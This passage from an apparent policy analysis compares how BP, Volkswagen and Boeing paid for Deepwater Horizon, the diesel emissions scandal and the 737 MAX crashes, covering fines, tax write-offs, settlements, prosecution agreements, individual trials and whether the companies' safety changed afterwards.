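BP's estimate of the total cost kept growing. The Congressional Research Service's *Liability and Compensation Issues Raised by the 2010 Gulf Oil Spill* cites an early figure of about $41 billion. In July 2016, BP put the total at $61.6 billion before tax and $44.0 billion after tax (BP 2016). Eighteen months later, it announced a further after-tax charge of about $1.7 billion, mainly for business claims, bringing the after-tax total to at least $45.7 billion. Press reports at the time put the total before tax at about $65 billion.

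Tax relief reduced the July 2016 total by more than a quarter. American companies could deduct compensation and clean-up costs from their taxable profit, as they would deduct wages, but could not deduct penalties. At the 35% rate of the time, a dollar of deductible compensation cost a company 65 cents, while a dollar of penalty cost the full dollar. In *Deepwater Horizon Settlement Comes with $5.35 Billion Tax Windfall*, the campaign group U.S. PIRG calculated that BP could deduct all of the $20.8 billion settlement except the Clean Water Act penalty:

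$15.3 billion × 35% = about $5.35 billion saved

Claims Journal's *BP Settlement Allows Oil Giant to Write Off $15.3B as Tax Deduction* (2015) adds that BP had already saved about $10 billion in tax by writing off $32 billion, which the article describes as clean-up costs. The $32 billion matches BP's 2010 provision for the whole spill, including the compensation fund, so it probably covers much more than clean-up. Because the write-off reduced BP's tax bill, taxpayers bore part of the cost of the spill.

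BP also gained from paying slowly. The court's *Consent Decree Among Defendant BP Exploration & Production Inc* (2016) spreads the $5.5 billion penalty over 15 annual instalments from 2017 to 2031, most of them about $379 million, with interest due in 2032. The decree caps interest on the natural-resource payments at an amount that implies a rate of only about 0.8% a year. If the same rate applies to the penalty, and BP would otherwise have borrowed at 4%, the penalty was worth about $4.2 billion on the day the decree took effect. Because the defendant was a subsidiary, the government also made the parent company guarantee the payments.

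BP's *Fourth quarter 2018 results* put that year's spill payments at $3.2 billion after tax, and BP paid another $2.4 billion in 2019. By 2025, annual payments had fallen to $1.17 billion, according to BP's annual report, which lists about $7.3 billion still owed. That includes $2.28 billion, or 41%, of the Clean Water Act penalty, more than 15 years after the explosion. Few of the executives who ran BP in 2010 will still be at the company when it makes the last payment.

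Punishment was a small part of BP's $61.6 billion in costs. The Clean Water Act penalty and a $525 million penalty from the US securities regulator, for misleading investors about how fast the oil was flowing, make up about 10% of that total. Adding the $4 billion criminal settlement raises the share to 16%. BP spent nearly all the rest on stopping the leak, cleaning up, restoring the coast and compensating people. Under a law Congress passed after the spill, 80% of the Clean Water Act penalty itself also goes to the Gulf region.

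For deterrence, the amount a company has to pay matters more than whether the law calls it compensation or punishment. BP's customers gave the oysterman almost no protection, but the courts and political pressure made BP bear a large part of his losses.

### Volkswagen in America and Europe

Under the Clean Air Act, Volkswagen faced a civil penalty of up to $37,500 for each car with a defeat device, or about $18 billion for the first 482,000 cars. It paid $1.5 billion in federal civil penalties, some of it for customs violations. Its other American settlements cost it far more.

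| Main civil payments in the United States | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Buybacks and compensation for owners and lessees | over 9.5 |
| Compensation for Volkswagen dealers | 1.2 |
| Projects to cut pollution from other vehicles | 2.9 |
| Compulsory investment in electric-car charging and promotion | 2.0 |
| Federal civil penalties | 1.5 |

An owner of one of Volkswagen's common two-litre diesels could sell it back for its trade-in value just before the scandal, plus at least $5,100 in compensation. Owners could instead keep the car, wait for an approved repair and still receive the compensation. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, reported in 2020 that more than 86% of those who completed a claim had given up their cars. Volkswagen later repaired and resold many of these cars, so the buybacks cost it less than the amount in the table.

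People who had breathed the fumes received nothing individually, since nobody could identify them. The nearest thing to compensation was the $2.9 billion for cutting pollution, which went into trusts that pay to replace old diesel trucks, buses and other dirty engines. Barrett, Speth and colleagues, who estimated the 59 early deaths, valued the damage to American health by the end of 2015 at about $450 million. They expected a further $840 million if all the cars stayed on the road unrepaired. The trusts therefore received over twice the estimated value of the health damage. In America, at least, Volkswagen's total payments were many times the value of that damage, mainly because it had also deceived half a million customers.

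European owners received much less, although they had bought most of the 11 million cars. The American limit on nitrogen oxides was about four times stricter than the European standard for the affected cars. European regulators accepted a software update, sometimes with a small added part, as a sufficient repair. Volkswagen had no quick repair that would satisfy the Americans, so buying the cars back was the obvious remedy. American regulators could also threaten Volkswagen with the $18 billion penalty, and American courts could include all the owners in one class action unless they opted out. Most European owners had to sue individually, and the national authorities responsible for policing the cars had often approved them.

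In 2020 Volkswagen agreed to pay up to €830 million to German owners who had joined a collective case, or between €1,350 and €6,257 each. That May, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that buyers could return their cars and recover the price minus a deduction for the distance they had driven. The claimant had bought a used Volkswagen Sharan for €31,490 and got back about €25,600. The deduction grows with every kilometre, so Volkswagen owed less to owners whose cases took longer. In 2022 Volkswagen settled with 91,000 claimants in England and Wales for £193 million, an average of about £2,100.

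In 2025 European courts were still deciding how much owners could claim. That August the EU's Court of Justice ruled in another case against Volkswagen that a manufacturer cannot escape liability merely because a regulator approved the car. But the court allowed national judges to subtract the benefit an owner got from driving the car, and to cap compensation at 15% of the price, or €4,500 for a €30,000 car, as long as the compensation remained adequate. In September Germany's Federal Court of Justice found fault with the shareholder vote that had approved Volkswagen's settlements with former managers and their insurers, reopening a dispute over who should bear some of the cost.

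German prosecutors fined Volkswagen €1 billion in 2018, in a non-criminal procedure. The penalty itself was €5 million, the legal maximum, and the other €995 million took away the profit Volkswagen had made from the offence. Volkswagen's subsidiaries Audi and Porsche paid €800 million and €535 million under the same rules. None of these payments depended on the damage to health, which was far greater in Europe than in the United States. In 2017 Guillaume Chossière and colleagues estimated that the affected cars sold in Germany alone would cause about 1,200 early deaths across Europe.

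Euronews puts the worldwide cost of Volkswagen's emissions scandal at more than €33 billion. Well over half of that arose in the United States, which had about 5% of the affected cars. The German fines and the American civil and criminal penalties together make up roughly a fifth of the total. Most of the rest compensated customers and dealers, repaired or bought back cars, or paid for lawyers. People with asthma who lived beside busy roads in Stuttgart had no claim, although car owners in Texas could sell their cars back on generous terms.

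### Boeing and the families

The penalty for an oil spill can be calculated from the number of barrels spilled, but no similar formula exists for a plane crash. Relatives have to prove their losses from each death, and most of them settled without a trial. Reuters reported in 2019 that the first families of Lion Air passengers to settle would receive at least $1.2 million each. Boeing's 2021 criminal settlement added a $500 million fund for the families of the 346 people who died, about $1.45 million per death.

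In November 2021 Boeing accepted responsibility for the Ethiopian Airlines crash in the civil cases and agreed not to blame the pilots or anyone else. In exchange, the families gave up their claims to punitive damages. Juries would still decide how much Boeing owed any family that did not settle. Boeing avoided a public trial over how badly it had behaved, and the risk that a jury angry about MCAS would award far more than the families had lost.

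The first of these trials to reach a verdict ended in Chicago in November 2025. The jury awarded $28.45 million to the family of Shikha Garg, a United Nations consultant who died on the Ethiopian flight. Boeing agreed to pay about $35.9 million, including interest. By then it had settled more than 90% of the lawsuits over both crashes and said it had paid billions of dollars, but the terms of most settlements are confidential. The verdict suggests that families who settled early may have accepted much less than an American jury would have given them.

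In September 2022 the US securities regulator fined Boeing $200 million and its former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, $1 million for misleading investors about the safety of the 737 MAX. The regulator put the money into a fund for investors, so the fines partly served as compensation. Boeing's shareholders also sued its directors in Delaware for failing to supervise safety. That case ended with the directors' insurers paying Boeing $237.5 million, so the directors lost none of their own money.

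Boeing's civil and criminal fines total less than $1 billion. The FAA, the regulator that Boeing's employees had misled, fined it much less. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay the FAA at least $17 million for fitting hundreds of planes with unapproved sensors, in a case unrelated to MCAS. Most of the money Boeing paid because of the crashes went to airlines and bereaved families.

### Orders to stop

The grounding of the 737 MAX hurt Boeing more than any court did. It lasted 20 months in the United States, about 22 in Europe and almost four years in China, where airlines resumed flights in January 2023. Boeing's early estimate of the cost, $18.6 billion, consisted of the $8.3 billion for airlines, $6.3 billion for building the planes more slowly and at a higher cost, and $4 billion for running a largely idle production line. If all 346 families had won as much as Garg's jury awarded, Boeing would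 have owed about $9.8 billion, little more than half of that estimate.

A grounding is also fast. The judge in BP's case had to establish fault and count barrels before setting a penalty, which took years. China's regulator grounded the 737 MAX one day after the second crash, before anyone had proved the cause. The authorities wanted to prevent a third crash, and punishing Boeing was a side effect. But they had been far too slow after the first. Grounding the plane in late 2018, when the FAA predicted more crashes in its own analysis, would have saved the 157 people on the Ethiopian flight and still cost Boeing billions.

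The FAA used the same kind of power after the Alaska Airlines accident in January 2024. It grounded 171 planes for about three weeks and limited Boeing's 737 MAX production to 38 planes a month. The FAA raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. Boeing had a long waiting list of customers, so the limit delayed its income.

Other orders hit companies that had done nothing wrong. In late May 2010 the American government suspended deep-water drilling in the Gulf, which stopped work on 33 exploratory wells, most of them belonging to BP's rivals. A federal judge blocked the suspension in June, but the government issued a new one in July and lifted it in October. Officials did not approve the first comparable new well until the end of February 2011. A government study in September 2010 estimated that the suspension would temporarily eliminate 8,000 to 12,000 jobs on the Gulf coast. BP set aside $100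 million for idle rig workers, but its 2012 class settlement excluded losses from the suspension. Rivals might therefore have wished that BP had been more careful, but they had no practical way to make it take more care.

The government's second order applied only to BP. On 28 November 2012 the EPA suspended BP from new federal contracts, including contracts to supply fuel to the armed forces and leases to drill in federal waters. The suspension lasted until 13 March 2014, almost 16 months. BP kept its existing contracts and leases and continued to pump oil from the Gulf. It objected to the ban enough to sue, but the effects were easy to reverse. Within a week of the agreement that ended the suspension, BP was the highest bidder for about two dozen new leases in the Gulf. The agreement required BP to follow rules on safety and ethics for five years.

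The threat to withhold approval of the 2016 diesels had already made Volkswagen confess. The company never sold new diesel models in America again, though in 2017 it repaired and sold leftover 2015 cars. Before the scandal it sold roughly 70,000 diesels a year there, worth about $1.7 billion at an assumed price of $25,000 each, although some of those buyers will have switched to a petrol Volkswagen. The dealers had built showrooms and hired staff partly to sell these diesels, and their $1.2 billion settlement compensated them for a ban that Volkswagen's engineers had caused.

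## Criminal charges against the companies and their employees

American prosecutors filed criminal charges against all three companies, but only BP's charges covered deaths. They charged Volkswagen and Boeing with deceiving the authorities. A false statement to a regulator usually leaves a written record. It is much harder to prove that someone's decision at work amounted to manslaughter.

A company cannot go to prison, so a criminal case against it can end only in payments, supervision and a conviction, and the conviction may lead it to lose government contracts. American federal law makes a company responsible for crimes its employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit. Prosecutors can therefore win a conviction against a company over the conduct of a few employees far below its board.

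### What the companies admitted

BP pleaded guilty to 14 counts in January 2013. Eleven were felony counts, one for each worker who died. According to MPR News' *BP to pay $4.5 billion in oil spill settlement* (2012), prosecutors brought them under the Seaman's Manslaughter Act, a law on misconduct or neglect by a ship's officers. A twelfth felony count was for obstructing Congress by giving it false figures for the leak. Only two counts, both misdemeanours, were for the spill itself, one under the Clean Water Act and one under a law protecting migratory birds.

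The plea cost BP $4 billion, of which less than a third was a fine. About $2.4 billion went to a wildlife foundation to restore the Gulf, and $350 million went to the National Academy of Sciences. Ausick (2012), in *BP Slapped with Massive Fine and Pleads Guilty to 11 Felony Counts*, puts the fine at $1.256 billion, slightly less than Pfizer had paid in 2009 over its marketing of a painkiller. Of that, $1.15 billion was for the water pollution offence, because American law allows a fine of up to twice the loss a crime causes. The fine for each felony was $500,000, so the eleven deaths added $5.5 million.

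BP's contractors admitted to less wrongdoing than BP did. Transocean pleaded guilty to one misdemeanour under the Clean Water Act and paid $400 million. Halliburton, whose cement had failed, pleaded guilty only to destroying computer simulations of the cement job after the accident and was fined $200,000.

Volkswagen pleaded guilty in March 2017 to three felonies: conspiring to defraud the United States and Volkswagen's American customers and to violate the Clean Air Act, obstructing justice, and importing cars by means of false statements. None of the charges concerned harm to people who had breathed the emissions. The obstruction took place in 2015, shortly before the company confessed, when about 40 Volkswagen and Audi employees deleted documents after a company lawyer hinted that staff would soon have to preserve them.

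Volkswagen paid a criminal fine of $2.8 billion. The federal sentencing guidelines, which judges must consult but need not follow, suggested $17 billion to $34 billion. Prosecutors accepted less partly because the company was already spending so much on car owners and on cutting pollution. Volkswagen also served three years' probation under an independent monitor.

The U.S. Department of Justice charged Boeing with one count of conspiracy to defraud the United States because two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need for a new model. The charging document quotes a January 2017 email in which a Boeing employee asked the FAA to delete MCAS from its training report because the software worked "way outside the normal operating envelope", although Boeing had by then extended MCAS to ordinary take-off speeds. The FAA required only brief computer-based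 training; simulator training could have cost Boeing up to $1 million a plane, according to CBS News' *Former Boeing test pilot Mark Forkner found not guilty of deceiving FAA*. Prosecutors could prove the charge without showing that the deception had caused either crash.

### Boeing's first agreement

Boeing did not plead guilty at first. In January 2021 it signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file a charge but drop it later if the company pays and keeps certain conditions. Press reports described a $2.5 billion settlement. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* divides the money as follows:

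| | $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | 243.6 | 10% |
| Compensation for airlines | 1,770 | 70% |
| Fund for the families of the dead | 500 | 20% |
| Total | 2,513.6 | |

The airlines' share may have cost Boeing little or nothing extra, because the compensation it had already paid them counted toward the total.

The fine matched what Boeing estimated it had saved by avoiding simulator training. The sentencing guidelines started from that saving and allowed a fine of between one and two times the amount, and prosecutors chose the bottom of the range. That is a weak deterrent if a company has any hope of escaping detection:

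expected gain from lying = saving − (chance of getting caught × fine)

If the fine equals the saving, lying is profitable unless the company is certain to be caught, and if the fine is twice the saving, lying is still profitable when the chance of being caught is below one half. Boeing eventually lost many times the saving, but it did so because planes crashed and regulators grounded the rest. Without the crashes, probably no one would have investigated the emails.

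Boeing's fine also was not based on the size of the harm. The law would have allowed a maximum of twice the loss, as in BP's case, but prosecutors based Boeing's maximum on the gain from the offense. In June 2024, lawyers for some of the victims' families asked for a fine of $24.78 billion, arguing that the 346 deaths were part of the loss.

The agreement was to last three years. It required Boeing to improve its controls against fraud and report on its progress, but not to accept an outside monitor. Prosecutors considered a monitor unnecessary because they believed the misconduct was not widespread and senior managers had not helped with it. They gave Boeing only partial credit for cooperating because it had frustrated their investigation for the first six months.

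The families learned of the agreement only after Boeing had signed it. In February 2020, a representative of the Ethiopian crash victims' families asked the Justice Department about the case, and the department replied that Boeing was not under criminal investigation. It later apologised and blamed an internal misunderstanding. In February 2023, Judge Reed O'Connor ruled in Texas that the department had broken the law by not consulting the families, but that he had no power to change the agreement. He wrote that Boeing's offence might be "the deadliest corporate crime in U.S. history", according to Insurance Journal.

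### The breach and two more deals

The agreement was due to expire on 7 January 2024. Two days earlier, the panel blew out of the Alaska Airlines plane. In May 2024 the Justice Department told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to create and enforce a proper anti-fraud programme. The families' lawyers argued that the accident had left prosecutors no choice.

Boeing could now face trial on the original charge, but in July it agreed to plead guilty instead. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government Status Report and Proposed Plea Agreement* (2024) sets out three years of probation under an independent monitor and a fine of $487.2 million. The fine was twice what Boeing had saved, and Boeing would get credit for the half it had already paid. It would also have to spend $455 million on compliance, quality and safety, about 75% more per year than it had planned to spend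 on its compliance programme.

O'Connor rejected the plea deal in December 2024 over its terms for the monitor, not the size of the fine (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, *Order*, 2024). He objected to a clause that told prosecutors to choose the monitor in keeping with the department's commitment to diversity and inclusion, which he thought would lead them to consider race. He also objected that the deal left the court almost no role. Prosecutors would choose the monitor from six candidates, Boeing could strike one, and ignoring the monitor's advice would not breach probation. Prosecutors had failed for three years to make Boeing comply, and O'Connor thought the court should step in.

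His ruling led to a deal that gave the court even less control. He had scheduled a trial for June 2025, but in May the Justice Department, by then under the Trump administration, signed a non-prosecution agreement with Boeing. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charge in return for payments and promises, so Boeing would have no conviction.

| | 2021 agreement | 2024 plea deal (rejected) | 2025 agreement |
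|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | no | yes | no |
| Total fine, including what Boeing had already paid | $243.6 million | $487.2 million | $487.2 million |
| Money for families | $500 million | for the judge to decide | a further $444.5 million |
| Required spending on compliance and safety | no fixed sum | $455 million | $455 million |
| Outside supervision | none | independent monitor | consultant hired by Boeing |
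| Length | 3 years | 3 years | 2 years |

The Justice Department valued the 2025 agreement at over $1.1 billion, made up of a new $243.6 million fine, the $444.5 million for families and the $455 million for compliance and safety. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) lets Boeing count towards the $455 million what it has spent on compliance and safety programmes since July 2024, ten months before it signed. Only the new fine, about a fifth of the total, is plainly a punishment.

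### Why the judge had to let Boeing go

Prosecutors defended the agreement mainly on the grounds that they might lose at trial. If a jury acquitted Boeing, the company would escape further punishment and the families would not receive the extra $444.5 million. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government Status Report and Consent Motion* (2025) adds that a monitor was less necessary because the FAA had placed many full-time inspectors in Boeing's factories since the Alaska Airlines accident.

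The families disagreed about settling the case. Relatives and lawyers speaking for more than 110 of the dead told prosecutors that they supported a settlement or did not oppose it. One relative wrote that the grief came back each time the case was in court. Boeing could not pay out the new fund until a judge dismissed the charge, so families who fought the dismissal were also delaying money for families who wanted it.

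About 30 families asked O'Connor to refuse and to appoint a special prosecutor. Catherine Berthet, whose daughter Camille died on the Ethiopian flight, told Fortune (2025) that Boeing was trying "to buy everyone off". The families argued that the fine was too low, that nobody independent would supervise Boeing, and that the deal let the company avoid a conviction by paying. They also feared that too much time had passed for prosecutors to bring the charge again if Boeing broke the agreement.

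O'Connor agreed with much of this. In his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, he called the government's worry about an acquittal "unserious", because Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer had signed a confession to every element of the crime. Under the 2021 agreement, Boeing could not dispute those facts at a trial. He doubted that a consultant chosen by Boeing would change a culture that prosecutors had described as criminal, and concluded that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public".

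O'Connor dismissed the charge anyway, on 6 November 2025. American prosecutors need a judge's permission to drop a case, but the judge may refuse only if the prosecutors have acted in bad faith, for example by taking a bribe. O'Connor could reject the plea deal in 2024 because judges have wide discretion over sentencing, which doesn't arise when prosecutors drop a case.

The families appealed, and the Fifth Circuit ruled against them on 31 March 2026. It held that the law on victims' rights entitles them to information, consultation and fair treatment, but not to a review of whether dropping the case was wise. It also refused to consider their complaint about the secret negotiation of the 2021 agreement, because Boeing's breach had ended the agreement and there was nothing left to set aside. In 2023 the same court had rejected an earlier petition as premature. The families asked the full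 court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling lets companies exploit a "mootness" loophole (Chiem (2026), *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*). The court refused in May 2026 (Curley (2026), *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*), so the families could appeal only to the Supreme Court.

The appeal judges settled one of the families' fears by reading the 2025 agreement to mean that prosecutors can bring the charge again if Boeing breaks its promises, despite the time that has passed.

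### The people on the rig and in the cockpit team

When BP pleaded guilty to manslaughter, it admitted that its two supervisors on the rig had negligently caused the eleven deaths. Prosecutors charged both men, Robert Kaluza and Donald Vidrine, with 22 counts of manslaughter each, but neither was convicted of any. The courts threw out half the counts because the Seaman's Manslaughter Act applies to people who run, maintain or navigate a ship, and the two men were in charge of a well. Prosecutors dropped the rest in December 2015 after deciding they could not prove gross negligence.

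BP had therefore pleaded guilty to eleven counts under a law that, the courts later held, did not cover the employees whose conduct made the company guilty. BP might have defeated those counts at trial, but a company facing a huge civil case has other reasons to plead guilty, such as ending the publicity and uncertainty.

Only the charge of polluting the water remained. Vidrine pleaded guilty and was sentenced to ten months' probation, 100 hours of community service and a $50,000 payment. A jury acquitted Kaluza in February 2016. Another jury had already acquitted David Rainey, a BP vice-president whom prosecutors accused of manipulating estimates of the leak. In 2013 a jury convicted Kurt Mix, an engineer, of obstruction for deleting text messages about the spill. A judge ordered a new trial because of juror misconduct, and Mix later pleaded guilty to a lesser offence and got six months'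 probation. A Halliburton manager who had destroyed evidence got a year's probation.

Nobody went to prison over the spill. Insurance Journal's *Jury Clears BP Manager of Clean Water Act Charge* (2016) notes that prosecutors charged no one in the well's onshore chain of command. Yet people onshore had designed the well, chosen the cement and set the schedule.

At Boeing, prosecutors charged only Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX. His lawyers presented him as a scapegoat, and in March 2022 a jury took less than two hours to acquit him of four counts of wire fraud. One juror called the affair a "corporate and regulatory failure of communication", according to Flying. The government later cited the verdict as evidence that Boeing might be acquitted too. O'Connor replied that Forkner had defended himself by blaming Boeing's culture, an argument unlikely to help Boeing.

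Across the three cases, the only individuals whose convictions in American courts stood were those who had pleaded guilty. Juries acquitted Rainey, Kaluza and Forkner, and the only person a jury convicted, Mix, won a new trial. This record gives prosecutors some reason to fear losing at trial, though none of the acquitted defendants had signed a confession like Boeing's.

### The Volkswagen managers

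Of the three companies, only Volkswagen had employees sentenced to prison. James Liang, an engineer who helped develop the cheating software, pleaded guilty in America and cooperated with prosecutors. In August 2017 a judge sentenced him to 40 months, more than prosecutors had asked for. Oliver Schmidt, who had run Volkswagen's environmental office in Michigan, had lied to regulators about why the cars failed road tests. FBI agents arrested him in Miami as he was about to fly home from a holiday, and he received seven years. He returned to Germany to serve part of his sentence and was paroled in January 2021, after four years in custody.

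Whether Volkswagen suspects were punished in the United States depended at least as much on where they lived as on their rank. American prosecutors charged 13 people, including the company's former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn. Most were in Germany, which does not extradite its citizens to countries outside the European Union.

German courts were slower and gave shorter sentences. In May 2025, after a trial of almost four years, a court in Braunschweig convicted four former managers of fraud. Two of them got prison terms: four and a half years for the man who had led diesel development, and two years and seven months for the former head of drive electronics. The most senior of the four, who had run development for the Volkswagen brand, received a suspended sentence, as did the fourth man. The verdicts were open to appeal, and cases against 31 other people were still pending in Germany.

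Winterkorn went on trial in Braunschweig in September 2024 and denied all the charges. Within weeks he had an accident at home, and the court suspended the case because of his health. Prosecutors had also charged Herbert Diess and Hans Dieter Pötsch, by then Volkswagen's chief executive and chairman, with telling investors about the scandal too late. Volkswagen paid €9 million on their behalf to end that case in 2020.

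Rupert Stadler, the former chief executive of Audi, was the highest-ranking person convicted. In 2023 he admitted in a Munich court that he had let dealers keep selling rigged cars after he should have realised what was wrong. He had spent four months in custody before the trial. The court gave him a 21-month suspended sentence and ordered him to pay €1.1 million. Two other former Audi managers also received suspended sentences.

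The table includes only the people described here. It leaves out most of those who stayed in Germany while facing American charges, and the 31 people whose German cases were pending.

| | Charged | Convicted | Sentenced to serve time in prison |
|---|---|---|---|
| BP vice-president | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| BP and Halliburton supervisors, manager and engineer | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Volkswagen and Audi chief executives and chairman | 4 | 1 | 0 |
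| Other Volkswagen and Audi managers | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Volkswagen engineer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Boeing senior executives | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Boeing chief technical pilot | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Two of the three prison sentences for managers came from Braunschweig and were open to appeal. Nobody above department head was sentenced to serve time. In a large company, bad news may never reach the top in writing, so senior executives can often truthfully say they did not know about a problem when junior ones cannot. Because this defence depends on not knowing, it also gives executives a reason not to ask.

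### Whether prosecutors should settle with companies

Prosecutors who settle with a company get money and reforms without the delay and risk of a trial. Supporters of settlements also argue that a conviction can ruin a company and punish thousands of employees who did nothing wrong. Their usual example is Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm with about 85,000 employees worldwide that collapsed after a jury convicted it in 2002 of obstructing the investigation into Enron. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005. HSToday wrote in 2021 that a conviction would bar Boeing, a huge defence contractor, from getting future government contracts.

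BP and Volkswagen both survived convictions, which makes the danger that a conviction will destroy a company look exaggerated. BP pleaded guilty to 12 felonies and later regained access to new federal contracts. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three and went on to sell more cars than before. In 2013 the legal scholar Gabriel Markoff found no listed company that had failed because of a conviction between 2001 and 2010. Andersen was different because its business depended almost entirely on clients trusting its honesty, and many of them had left before the verdict. Boeing agreed to plead guilty in 2024, so its lawyers evidently thought it could survive a conviction.

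Critics say settlements let companies treat crimes as a business expense. In the American Economic Liberties Project's *Economic Liberties Slams DOJ’s “Sweetheart Deal” with Boeing* (2025), the campaigner William McGee accuses the Justice Department of letting Boeing "pay its way out of any accountability". The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), which generally sides with business, nearly agrees on the facts. Its commentary describes a non-prosecution agreement as the best result a company can get short of prosecutors dropping the matter, and a remarkable one for a company they have already charged. Boeing's fines under both agreements total less than three days of its 2024 revenue.

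The critics' best argument concerns the consequences of Boeing's breach rather than the size of the fine, because Boeing's other losses from the crashes were much larger. A deferred prosecution agreement depends on the threat that a company will face trial if it breaks its promises. The prosecutors who had negotiated the deal said Boeing broke them, and the company then had to pay a second fine of the same size, more money for the families and the cost of a consultant. Other companies with such agreements can now expect that a breach may lead to another settlement.

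BP's history suggests that a conviction may not deter much either. When the Deepwater Horizon exploded, another BP subsidiary was still on probation for a 2005 explosion at its Texas refinery that killed 15 workers. Probation is a weaker threat to a company than to a person, because a company that violates it can't go to prison and can only be made to pay more.

Some critics therefore want prosecutors to charge the people responsible instead. Brandon Garrett, who studies corporate crime, found that prosecutors charged no individuals in about two thirds of American deferred and non-prosecution agreements from 2001 to 2014. Settlements can make cases against individuals easier to bring, because they usually require the company to provide documents and witnesses. Boeing's 2021 agreement included this requirement, and prosecutors then charged only Forkner.

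The 2025 agreement lasts until at least May 2027. Prosecutors alone will decide whether Boeing has kept it.

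## Whether companies behaved differently afterwards

BP had already been punished for two serious accidents in America before the Macondo well blew out, so its record is an early test of whether punishment changes a company. In March 2005, operators at its Texas City refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which shot out of an open stack and exploded. The blast killed 15 contract workers in and around temporary trailers that BP had put close to the unit. A year later, a BP pipeline in Alaska leaked about 4,800 barrels of oil onto the snow. According to ProPublica, BP was warned in 2002 to check the pipe and had not done so.

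### BP before and after the spill

Two guilty pleas in 2007 cost BP $70 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Prosecution of Environmental Crimes by the Environment and Natural Resources Division* (2007). Each plea also carried three years' probation.

| Penalties before April 2010 | $ million |
|---|---|
| Workplace safety fine, Texas City (2005) | 21 |
| Criminal fine, Texas City (2007) | 50 |
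| Criminal fine, restitution and community payments, Alaska (2007) | 20 |
| Civil penalty for air pollution, Texas City (2009) | 12 |
| Total | 103 |

BP's profits from 2005 to 2009 were roughly $100 billion, about a thousand times as much. But BP set aside more than $2 billion for victims of the Texas City explosion, and by September 2010 it had done about $1.4 billion of corrective work there, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *BP Products to Pay Largest Single-facility Clean Air Act Penalty*. BP therefore had a substantial financial reason to prevent another explosion.

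Inspectors from OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator, returned to Texas City in 2009 to check whether BP had kept its promises. They found improvements, but also 270 uncorrected faults and 439 new violations that they considered wilful, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *BP agrees to pay more than $13 million and abate violations*. An OSHA timeline lists two more deaths at the refinery in 2008. In Claims Journal's *BP Refinery in Texas Hit with Record $87 Million Fine* (2009), the refinery's manager called its safety efforts among the most strenuous the industry had ever seen. OSHA withdrew 110 of the new violations after seeing more documents, but BP still paid $50.6 million for the uncorrected faults and $13 million for most of the remaining violations.

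Even less had changed in BP's drilling business. In 2007 the Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents but cannot fine anyone, had recommended that oil companies track the warning signs of a major accident, such as overdue checks on safety equipment. The board's *At the Time of 2010 Gulf Blowout, Transocean, BP, Industry Associations* (2012) reports that BP and Transocean were still judging safety mainly by how often workers slipped, fell or were hit by dropped objects. On the day of the Macondo blowout, executives had flown out to the rig partly to praise the crew for its low injury rate, which is also what contractors at Texas City had been celebrating at a lunch just before the refinery exploded.

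The board also found that the crew had no written procedure for the pressure test they misread. BP's plan for closing the well changed five times in the final week, and investigators found no record of a formal risk assessment for any of the changes. Texas City had given BP a motive to be safer, but managers who watched injury rates could believe they were already succeeding. A rig can go years without a blowout, so managers can't learn much about the chance of one from a low injury rate.

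BP said it had made substantial changes after 2010, according to the Los Angeles Times' *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill* (2012). By its own count, its most serious leaks of oil, gas and other dangerous materials fell from 74 in 2011 to 20 in 2013. But it was also selling oil fields and refineries in those years, including the Texas City refinery, which left it with fewer sites that could leak.

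In September 2022 a fire at BP's refinery near Toledo, Ohio, killed two brothers who worked there (U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2024)). As at Texas City, a vessel had overfilled with flammable liquid. AIHA (2024), an association of workplace health specialists, reports that operators faced more than 3,700 alarms in the 12 hours before the fire. Investigators found that the refinery had learned neither from Texas City nor from its own experience in 2019, when the same vessel had filled with the same liquid. BP had investigated that incident but introduced no new safeguards, according to Chemistry World. One fire can't show whether BP as a whole became safer, but it does show that one of its refineries still hadn't applied the lessons of Texas City 17 years later, even though that disaster had cost BP billions.

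### Boeing and Volkswagen under supervision

Boeing's 2021 agreement with prosecutors had two days left when a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines plane. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug so that others could repair rivets, and closed it without the four bolts that hold it in place. Nobody had made the required record of the work.

The missing bolts are weaker evidence against the agreement than they seem, because the agreement was supposed to stop Boeing's employees from deceiving regulators and set no conditions on how the company built planes. In September 2025, the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for hundreds of quality violations and for an incident that bears more directly on the agreement. The FAA said that a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague who certified planes on the FAA's behalf to approve a 737 MAX that the colleague had found did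 not meet the standards, so that Boeing could keep to its delivery schedule. This happened between September 2023 and February 2024, when Boeing was under the agreement or had barely left it, and Boeing's staff had reported the same kind of pressure in surveys years before.

Volkswagen had to accept an outside monitor, Larry Thompson, a former deputy US attorney general. His first public report, in August 2018, identified two minor violations of the settlements. Volkswagen had left required information out of a handbook for American managers and had failed to tell California's regulators about planned emissions tests. *Volkswagen's effort to stop scandals needs more work, report says*, a *New York Times* article reprinted by Pulse Uganda, adds that Volkswagen reported both lapses itself but still lacked an adequate system for whistleblowers. Thompson also objected to some of the company's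 claims that legal privilege and privacy let it withhold information from him, and had criticised it for replacing too few people (DW's *VW auditor* (2018)).

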